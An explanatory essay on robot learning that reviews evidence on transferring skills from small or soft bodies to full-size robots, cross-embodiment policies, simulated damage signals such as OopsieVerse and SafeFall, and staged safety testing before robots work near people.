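One of the four is Bongard (2011), *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*. His simulated robots had to reach a light 20 metres away. He evolved their neural networks rather than training them with reinforcement learning. Each run began with 400 random networks, and the program repeatedly discarded bad ones and made slightly altered copies of the rest.

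The robots began each attempt as legless, eel-like bodies and grew legs as they moved. Once a network succeeded, Bongard made the legs grow progressively sooner, until the robots had full-length legs from the start. In 5,000 runs with four-legged and six-legged robots, he compared this approach with evolving networks for the legged body alone and with other patterns of growth.

Growth within each attempt helped most on the harder problems. With it, the six-legged robots learned to reach the light significantly faster in all five versions of the task, but the four-legged ones learned significantly faster only in the version that required the sharpest turn. The resulting networks also performed better when Bongard disturbed the robots with small random pushes. He suggested that the legless body made the early stages easier because it couldn't fall over, so the robot could learn to propel itself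 with its spine before it had to balance.

When each robot kept one body throughout an attempt and only later generations had longer legs, learning was slower than with no growth. Networks that had worked in the old body suddenly received different sensor readings in response to the same commands, and they took many generations to recover. In another test, growth helped most when robots experienced the adult body during the first stage of training. Copying a policy straight from ToddlerBot to a G1 would resemble the sudden change that slowed learning.

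Bongard also built a physical robot that rose from a prone position to standing while it walked. Once the robot had found a gait, the motors that raised its body could be removed and the gait still worked. The evidence about learning speed, however, comes entirely from simulation. His robots changed shape, whereas a safe infant robot would mainly have to gain weight and strength.

Later results have been mixed. According to *An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers* (Naya-Varela, Faina and Duro, 2020), published studies show that growth doesn't always speed up learning and can lead to worse results than a fixed body. The paper uses four-legged walking to look for the conditions in which growth helps. Bongard's comparisons suggest that one condition is how abruptly the body changes.

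A related claim is that an infant's early limits make learning easier by reducing how much there is to learn at once. Patricia Shaw's *Robots may care for you in old age* (2019) describes a test of this on iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. Her team locked some of the robot's joints and blurred its vision to match a newborn's. The robot itself lifted each limit when it had stopped learning anything new under it. Shaw reports that the robot learned faster and more accurately this way, but gives no figures.

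A program can lock and release joints in any robot, weak or strong. If the advantage of infancy comes mostly from having less to learn, a full-size robot could get it by starting with some joints locked, without the difficulty of transferring skills to another body. The small body's remaining advantage would be that it does less damage.

### One policy for many bodies

A policy could also learn how movement depends on the body by practising in many different bodies. It receives a description of each body, such as its limb lengths, mass and motor limits, and can then adjust to one it has never controlled. Several groups tried this in 2025 and 2026, training in simulation because building so many robots would be impractical.

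*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) covers 1,012 simulated humanoids, four-legged robots and six-legged robots. The researchers set aside a fifth of the bodies for testing, trained a separate policy for each of the others, and then trained one network to imitate all of those policies. Using all the training bodies instead of 5 percent of them raised the average reward on unseen bodies from 18 to nearly 30. Performance on four-legged and six-legged robots stopped improving at about 100 training bodies of the same kind, while performance on humanoids was still improving when all the training bodies were used. Collecting more data from the smallest set of bodies helped very little.

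The largest overall scale used for the simulated bodies was only 1.5 times the smallest, though individual leg parts varied by up to a factor of four. On hardware, a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, walked well under the policy's control, even when the researchers restricted one knee. An H1 humanoid also walked, though less well. Neither robot was in the training set, but the team had based the simulated bodies partly on both, and the closest simulated humanoid differed from the H1 by only about 10 cm in height.

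Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, used a wider range of bodies. They started with 50 existing robot designs, from the Nao, a humanoid about 58 cm tall, to the 1.8-metre H1, and varied them to produce up to 10 million bodies in a training run. To test transfer, they left one design out of training and then ran the policy on a real robot of that design.

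| Real robot left out of training | Result |
|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | Walked well, even when pushed |
| MAB Silver Badger (four legs and a spine joint) | Walked well, even when pushed |
| Booster T1 (humanoid) | Walked forwards and sideways, but often fell when turning or going backwards |
| Unitree H1 (humanoid) | Too unstable to transfer |

When Bohlinger and Peters added the H1 to the training set, the new policy walked well on the real H1 in every direction. Training on millions of other bodies, many of them smaller, hadn't been enough to achieve this. The earlier policy probably managed the H1 because it had practised in very similar bodies. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports another policy that works across varied humanoids without retraining, but its designers had to choose separate randomization ranges for each robot.

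Robot arms have given stronger results, perhaps because an arm fixed to a base doesn't have to balance. Fan and colleagues trained OmniAct on about 800,000 simulated arms. Excluding extremes, the arms' reach ranged from 0.86 to 1.74 metres and their mass from 3.9 to 18.3 kg. The team tested how the number of training arms affected success with unseen arms in unseen scenes.

| Training arms | Success with unseen arms |
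|---|---|
| About 100,000 | 36.2% |
| About 400,000 | 56.5% |
| About 800,000 | 63.0% |

The last doubling added 6.5 points, while the two before it added about 10 each, so the gains were shrinking but hadn't stopped.

Without further training, OmniAct then completed 14 of 20 pick-and-place attempts on a real Franka Panda arm and 13 of 20 on a real OpenYAM. The Franka weighs 18.3 kg, and in the team's models its joints are more than 100 times as stiff as the OpenYAM's. The OpenYAM weighs 3.6 kg, less than almost all the training arms. A comparison policy trained on the same data, but given no description of the arm's joints, succeeded 11 times on the Franka and never on the OpenYAM. It had been only 5 points worse than OmniAct on unseen simulated arms, so a description of the joints seems to matter most when the arm is unusual.

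OmniAct also used different movements on different arms. The short Lite6 arm came in from the side to pick up an object at the edge of its reach, while the OpenYAM reached the same spot from above. Copying one arm's movement exactly would have failed on the other.

This is good evidence that one policy can control both light and heavy arms. But its training included heavy arms from the beginning, so the policy never had to transfer skill from weak bodies to strong ones. A fairer test would be to train the policy only on arms under 5 kg and then run it on arms over 15 kg.

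### The missing small-to-large experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a robot physically in a small or soft body and then moved the skill to a full-size one. The nearest case for size is a study by Makarun and colleagues, described by Pascoa and colleagues, that tuned a controller on a small physical vehicle and transferred it to a simulated full-size one. The controller mostly worked but needed more tuning, probably because some properties of the two vehicles didn't match. The nearest case for softness is the swap between silicone and TPU manipulators, neither of which is a strong robot.

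A direct test would use two robots of the same shape, one twice as tall as the other, and compare four ways of teaching the large one to walk:

- It learns from scratch on hardware.
- It starts with a policy that the small robot learned on hardware.
- It starts with the same policy, converted for size as Pascoa and colleagues did.
- It starts with a policy trained in a simulation of the large robot.

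Each version would then practise on the large robot until it reached the same walking speed. Researchers would count the hours, falls and repairs, including those from training on the small robot. The comparison needs the simulated version because training on a small robot first could easily beat learning from scratch and still be a waste of time if simulation works better.

If the large robot would otherwise learn from scratch, training the small robot first would have to prevent only a small share of the large robot's falls to pay for itself. In the earlier cost example, training the small robot cost US$1,294, and each fall by the large robot cost about US$108 in repairs and lifting. The training would break even if it prevented 12 of the large robot's 600 falls, or about 50 if the small robot broke as often as ToddlerBot.

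Nobody has done the experiment, perhaps because it would be expensive. On the same assumptions, five runs from scratch on the large robot would cost about US$344,000. A laboratory could begin with robots 30 and 60 cm tall, which are both cheap to repair. That would test whether movement skills carry over to a larger body, but not to one large enough for falls to be dangerous.

Softness would be cheaper to test, because one arm with adjustable stiffness can serve as both the soft body and the stiff one. Researchers could train the arm at a soft setting, then stiffen it all at once in some runs and gradually in others. In a third group of runs, they could train it at the stiff setting throughout. Comparing how often the stiff arm exceeded a force limit in each group would show whether habits learned in a soft arm are helpful or dangerous in a stiff one.

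## Whether a robot trained where mistakes are cheap learns to avoid costly ones

Simulators, soft bodies and padded rooms make early mistakes harmless, so training with them may not teach a robot to avoid some of those mistakes. A policy that learned to hit things during training can transfer perfectly to a strong robot and still be dangerous.

### Why harmless mistakes may teach nothing

In reinforcement learning, a policy changes only in response to reward. Suppose a robot earns one point for getting a plate onto a counter, and each step of delay multiplies the value of that point by a discount factor of 0.99. Dropping the plate takes 50 steps and lowering it gently takes 100. If plates can't break, dropping is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61 points, and lowering is worth about 0.37, so the robot learns to drop plates.

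Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) argue in *OOPSIEVERSE* that most simulators don't measure damage, so a policy can look successful while relying on behaviour that would be destructive in a real home. In an example from the preprint version, *OopsieVerse* (2026), a simulated arm had to place a plate on a counter and lost reward at every step in proportion to the plate's distance from its target. With no penalty for damage, the arm learned to drop the plate.

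The objection applies equally to soft bodies and padded rooms. A soft arm loses no reward when it swings into a shelf, and neither does a humanoid when it falls on foam or falls while wearing padding that stiffens on impact.

Robots learn to avoid mistakes that interfere with their task. The simulated robots that Ossmy and colleagues trained on infants' paths walked best when they were not penalized for falling, presumably because falling already reduced the distance they covered. The objection is about harm that has no effect on the task or even speeds it up, such as pressing too hard, slamming a door or knocking over one glass while reaching for another.

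Practising where mistakes do serious damage wouldn't by itself teach a robot to avoid them. A full-strength arm that cracks a real plate gets the same reward as one that doesn't, unless a sensor or a person reports the crack. The robot needs a damage signal wherever it practises. Supporters of low-harm practice can therefore reply that it lets designers record and penalise harmful actions without anyone getting hurt.

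### A health value for every object

Balaji and colleagues built such a signal for household robots. Their software adds damage to two existing simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa, and includes 32 tasks. Most of the tasks have a shortcut that reaches the goal but risks breaking something.

The robot and every tracked object start with a health of 100. The software keeps a separate value for each rigid part, and an object's health is that of its most damaged part. At each time step *t*, a part's health *h* changes by

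*h*(*t*) = *h*(*t* − 1) − (*d*mech + *d*therm + *d*fluid),

where the three *d* terms are mechanical, heat and liquid damage.

To calculate mechanical damage, the software splits each contact force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration and a component at right angles to it. It adds up the sizes of these components over all contacts to get *F*∥ and *F*⊥. A blow that changes the part's motion mostly raises *F*∥, while steady squeezing mostly raises *F*⊥. The damage is

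*d*mech = Λ × max(α*F*∥ + β*F*⊥ − *E*, 0).

Here α and β set how much each kind of force matters, *E* is the load the part can take unharmed, and Λ is how quickly it loses health beyond that load. For a wineglass, *OopsieVerse* gives α = 1, β = 0.5, *E* = 15 and Λ = 100. A blow with an *F*∥ of 15 does no harm, but one of 16 removes all 100 points of health in a single step. A coffee cup has an *E* of 150 and a Λ of 1, so a blow of 160 removes only 10 points.

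Heat and liquid damage also start at a threshold. A laptop, for example, loses health once more than 20 particles of simulated water touch it. Only OmniGibson tracks temperature and liquids, so these two kinds of damage don't work in RoboCasa.

In reinforcement learning, the robot then receives

*r* = *R*task − *w*(*d*mech + *d*therm + *d*fluid),

where *R*task is the ordinary reward and *w* is the weight on damage. In the plate task *w* was 2. By the formula, a drop that put a load of 55 on the plate would cost the plate 50 points of health and the robot 100 points of reward, which makes the slower placement worthwhile.

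### Success with and without damage

The health values can be used to measure how often robots do harm while completing a task. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy to wipe a counter by having it copy human demonstrations, some of them careless. The policy finished the job in every attempt, which would earn a perfect score on a standard test, but every object, including the robot, kept a health above 95 in only 35 percent of attempts.

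They also tested GR00T, a general-purpose robot policy from NVIDIA, without training it further. Here a safe success meant finishing with no damage at all.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% |
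| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% |
| Attach a camera | 8% | 4% |

GR00T completed an average of 60 percent of attempts, but only 11 percent without damage. The paper reports 30 attempts per task, though the percentages for individual tasks are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 attempts better. The 11 percent figure excludes attempts that caused even light scrapes, but some of the damage was serious. In the microwave-door task, the scene's health averaged about 34 out of 100.

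Balaji and colleagues then added the damage penalty to reinforcement learning in three tasks.

| Task | Starting point | Safe success without the penalty | Safe success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cereal box on a shelf | Policy trained on demonstrations | 13% | 33% |
| Move a glass of water | Policy trained on demonstrations | 20% | 100% |
| Place a plate | Untrained policy | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

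The plate result is the most direct answer to the objection, because the robot learned from scratch and the damage penalty caused the improvement. But the task was easy, since the robot started with the plate in its hand. The gain with the cereal box may have been smaller because of the training method, which left the original policy unchanged and only learned to steer it towards its safer movements. This method could do little if the policy had few safe movements.

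These scores use the same damage formula as the training, so they don't show whether the formula matches real harm. A test on a real Franka Panda arm gives some evidence that it does. The arm shelved a cereal box near fragile objects and poured water near a laptop. Two policies each ran ten trials of each task. The first learned from demonstrations that people recorded without seeing any health values. The second learned from a larger set, after the team removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95.

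| Outcome on the real arm | Without damage information | With damaging demonstrations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 70% | 75% |
| Completed safely | 5% | 65% |
| Unsafe behaviour | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 of 20 trials to 3 of 20. If the two policies were equally unsafe, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 3,000 comparisons. The real objects had no health values, so the researchers judged safety by watching for spills, breakage and toppled objects. Both policies learned by imitation, so the test shows that health values can be used to select safer demonstrations, but not that a policy trained with the damage penalty would stay safe on a real arm.

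### Learning to touch gently

A damage penalty can also work too well. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated Shadow Dexterous Hand to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force. They defined impact as the rise in force from one time step to the next, so that a gradual press counted as gentler than a sudden one. An impact of *m* newtons at a fingertip cost the robot

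*m* / (1 + e^(−2(*m* − 2))).

Under this formula, the hand loses about 5 points for a sudden 5-newton press, but only 0.6 points in total for five steps of 1 newton each. Success earned one point, so only the gradual press left a net gain. The hand learned to press the block suddenly when trained without the penalty, but with the penalty it learned not to touch the block at all, because its first clumsy contacts lost it points before it had ever completed the task.

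Huang and colleagues solved this by training a set of neural networks to predict the penalty for each action and giving the robot extra reward when the prediction was wrong, provided that the real penalty was small. This encouraged light touches whose penalties the networks could not yet predict accurately. The hand learned to press gently as quickly as it had learned to press hard without a penalty.

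The team also tested a "fragile" block, where an impact above 3 newtons ended the attempt with a loss of reward. Hands trained on this reward alone broke the block a few times and then avoided it. Hands trained with the impact penalty and curiosity about that penalty learned the task, both in simulation and on a real hand pressing a foam block. The real experiments used only three training runs per method, but they show that a robot with touch sensors can learn gentleness on hardware.

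The plate-placing robot managed without curiosity, probably because its reward rose steadily as the plate approached the counter. The hand received its reward only at the end, after penalties for every clumsy touch. Designers therefore have to match the penalty to the task. They can let a robot learn the basic skill first and add the penalty afterwards, as Balaji and colleagues did with the glass of water.

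### Learning to fall

Late in 2025, several groups used damage signals to teach humanoids how to fall. *SafeFall* describes a policy for the Unitree G1 trained with penalties for contact forces, especially the peak force, and for overloaded joints. The designers weighted the forces by how fragile and expensive each part was. A force on the head or hands counted 1,000 times as much as the same force on a shin or shoulder, and 2,000 times as much as one on the torso. A separate network detected falls about 0.4 seconds before impact.

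The team compared responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. In damping mode, the motors stop holding a pose and only resist movement.

| Response to a fall | Average peak contact force | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running the walking policy | 4,036 N | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 3,132 N | 82% |
| Switch to damping mode | 3,138 N | 56% |
| SafeFall policy | 1,279 N | 0.7% |

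The paper's headline figure is that SafeFall cut peak contact force by 68.3 percent compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk as it hits the ground. Compared with damping mode, a more sensible response, SafeFall cut it by about 59 percent.

On a real G1, the researchers measured impulse (force multiplied by the time it acts) instead of peak force. With SafeFall, the peak impulse over a tenth of a second was 22.1 percent lower than in damping mode. A softer landing spreads the same change of momentum over a longer time, so it can reduce the peak force much more than the impulse. This test is consistent with the simulated result but doesn't confirm its size.

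These policies also show why it is useful to train where mistakes do little harm. SafeFall used 81,920 simulated runs that ended in falls to train and check its fall-prediction network, and started many of the falling policy's practice attempts from the same data. At the US$108 per fall in the earlier example, that many falls by a large real robot would cost almost US$9 million.

A badly chosen reward can teach a robot a harmful habit. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025) first rewarded a simulated G1 humanoid for bracing itself with its arms. The robot learned to ram its straight arms into the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. They dropped that reward and penalised contact forces, overloaded motors and joints that hit their limits. The robot then learned to bend its arms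 into a triangle that spread the load, and a real G1 did the same when someone pushed it over.

Past damage can help designers choose the weights. In *Robot Crash Course*, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) knew from earlier experiments that their 16 kg two-legged robot most often damaged its head, followed by its shoulders and elbows. They gave the head a weight of 4, the shoulders 3, the elbows 2 and everything else 1. After training, the physical robot fell into ten different poses without noticeable damage, although the team didn't measure the forces.

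In another simulation, the robot carried a battery pack on its back. When protecting the battery had the same weight in training as protecting every other part, the battery took an impact of more than 3,322 newtons in one fall in twenty. When the designers marked it as fragile by raising its weight to 5, that figure dropped to 811 newtons, and in at least half of the falls nothing touched the battery.

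The penalty may matter less when a robot copies people who already fall well. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, trained a simulated G1 on five human examples of falling and getting up. The peak force inside its joints averaged 41.0 newtons with damage penalties and further training, and 41.9 with a policy that only followed key poses from the examples, a trivial difference given how much the results varied. Both policies caused less severe impacts than letting the robot collapse. Tests on the real G1 scored only whether it got up again, which it did in all ten trials on a mat and eight of ten on a slippery surface.

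### What a damage signal leaves out

All these signals depend on numbers that people chose. OopsieVerse sets thresholds for individual objects and uses default mechanical settings for the rest. With the defaults, a blow needs an *F*∥ of 1,030 to destroy an object in one step, compared with 16 for a wineglass. A robot that trained around a crystal bowl with default settings would learn that it could safely hit the bowl.

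The robot's α is only 0.01, so a sudden blow counts as damage only above 7,000, while a steady squeeze counts from 70. Training with these settings gives a policy almost no incentive to protect the arm from sharp knocks.

Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their damage models are approximate and that users have to set the values by hand. They think language models and models that process images could supply much of this information. Such models might be able to tell that a wineglass is more fragile than a saucepan, but Zhang and colleagues warned in their survey of contact tasks that these models still estimate forces poorly.

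Errors in simulated physics also affect the signal directly, because it comes from contact forces, which simulators often get wrong. SafeFall ignores contact between neighbouring parts of the robot because slight overlaps in the simulated body produced enormous false forces. Strauch and colleagues capped forces at 10,000 newtons during training for a similar reason. The cap is sensible, but it means that a real blow of 20,000 newtons would count the same as one of 10,000.

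Even when the health values are accurate, a robot penalized for damage can still gain by causing it if the reward for the task is larger than the penalty. In the water task, the robot earned 300 points for success, and damage had a weight of one. If each lost point of health took away one point of reward, the robot could leave a laptop with 1 percent of its health and still gain about 200 points. The designers therefore also ended the attempt with a large penalty if any object's health reached zero. Constrained learning would instead limit the total damage, and *OopsieVerse* explains how to use the health values that way, but such limits usually apply to the average damage across attempts.

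OopsieVerse's heat model leaves out some harms. It could penalise the robot for melting the plastic bowl on the hot stove if somebody had listed the bowl, but it has no term for the smoke that follows, or for a robot that leaves the stove on and goes to another room.

The most important omission is people. None of OopsieVerse's lists of damage settings includes a person, and the falling policies protect only the robot. Injury depends on which part of the body the robot hits and whether the person can move away, so a simulator can't treat a person as just another fragile object. Engineers can find a wineglass's damage threshold by breaking a few, but they can't test people that way. They could use ISO's contact limits as thresholds for a simulated person, but the simulated person would also have to move and react realistically.

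On a physical robot, the same reply to the objection requires sensors. A soft or padded body also weakens the blow that the robot's sensors measure, so designers have to use the stronger robot's stiffness, speed and weight to estimate how hard that robot would have hit.

### Evidence for each step up in strength or freedom

Held and colleagues' bound suggests how much testing a stronger robot needs. Suppose that a robot makes *n* attempts without an unsafe action. Researchers can then be about 95 percent confident that *p*, the probability of one, is below 3/*n*, as long as the attempts resemble its future work. To keep expected damage per attempt below a limit *L*, they need

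*n* ≥ 3*D*/*L*.

For example, let *L* be 50 cents. If the worst accident would cost US$50, 300 clean attempts are enough. If it would cost US$5,000, the robot needs 30,000, which would take three weeks of non-stop testing at one attempt a minute. A clean record on a small robot is therefore weak evidence that a large one is safe, even if the policy behaves identically on both.

This is a reason to raise a force or speed limit gradually, and to check at each stage whether the robot's existing errors would be acceptable at the next. For example, if engineers want to raise an arm's stiffness to 2,000 newtons per metre and keep its force below 30 newtons, its position errors during contact have to stay below 1.5 cm. They can measure these errors while the arm is still soft, but they have to test it again after stiffening it, because a stiffer arm may move differently.

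The table suggests what to test at each step.

| Step | New danger | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| From simulation to a restrained real robot | Simulated forces may be wrong | Measured forces match the simulation in deliberate, gentle collisions |
| From a soft arm to a stiff one | The same error presses harder | Errors recorded on the soft arm would stay within the force limit |
| From a small body to a large one | Falls release more energy and need different timing | Few falls with a support that catches the robot, and measured impacts when it does fall |
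| From a laboratory to an empty home | Unfamiliar objects and surfaces | Safe behaviour with fragile objects that the robot never trained on |
| From an empty home to one with people | Injury | Forces and pressures on a test dummy within limits for each part of the body |

Tests with unfamiliar objects matter most for deciding whether a robot's caution carries over to new situations. Balaji and colleagues varied the positions and sizes of objects in their simulated tests of imitation policies but kept the same tasks, so their results don't show whether a robot that learned to be careful around a wineglass would also be careful around a glass lamp. Researchers could leave some fragile objects out of training, then measure how hard the robot hits them. If it handles them as gently as the familiar ones, it has learned something general about avoiding damage. Otherwise, it needs a guard that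 limits force everywhere.

SafeFall works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, and its designers note that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage. A robot that passed every test in their laboratory would still need new tests before working near a staircase.

Simulation can reduce the number of real tests but can't replace them, since *MANIGUARD*'s simulated results showed which policy was safer but not how safe it was. Real trials should count damage separately from success, since GR00T succeeded with the microwave door in 92 percent of attempts but did damage in nearly all of them.

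Testing must also continue after the robot starts work, because homes change. An operator could run the first robots in each new setting at reduced speed, record every hard contact and near miss, and return to the previous speed limit if these become more frequent. The operator would also need to repeat the tests after any retraining, because the new policy may take unsafe actions that the old one avoided.
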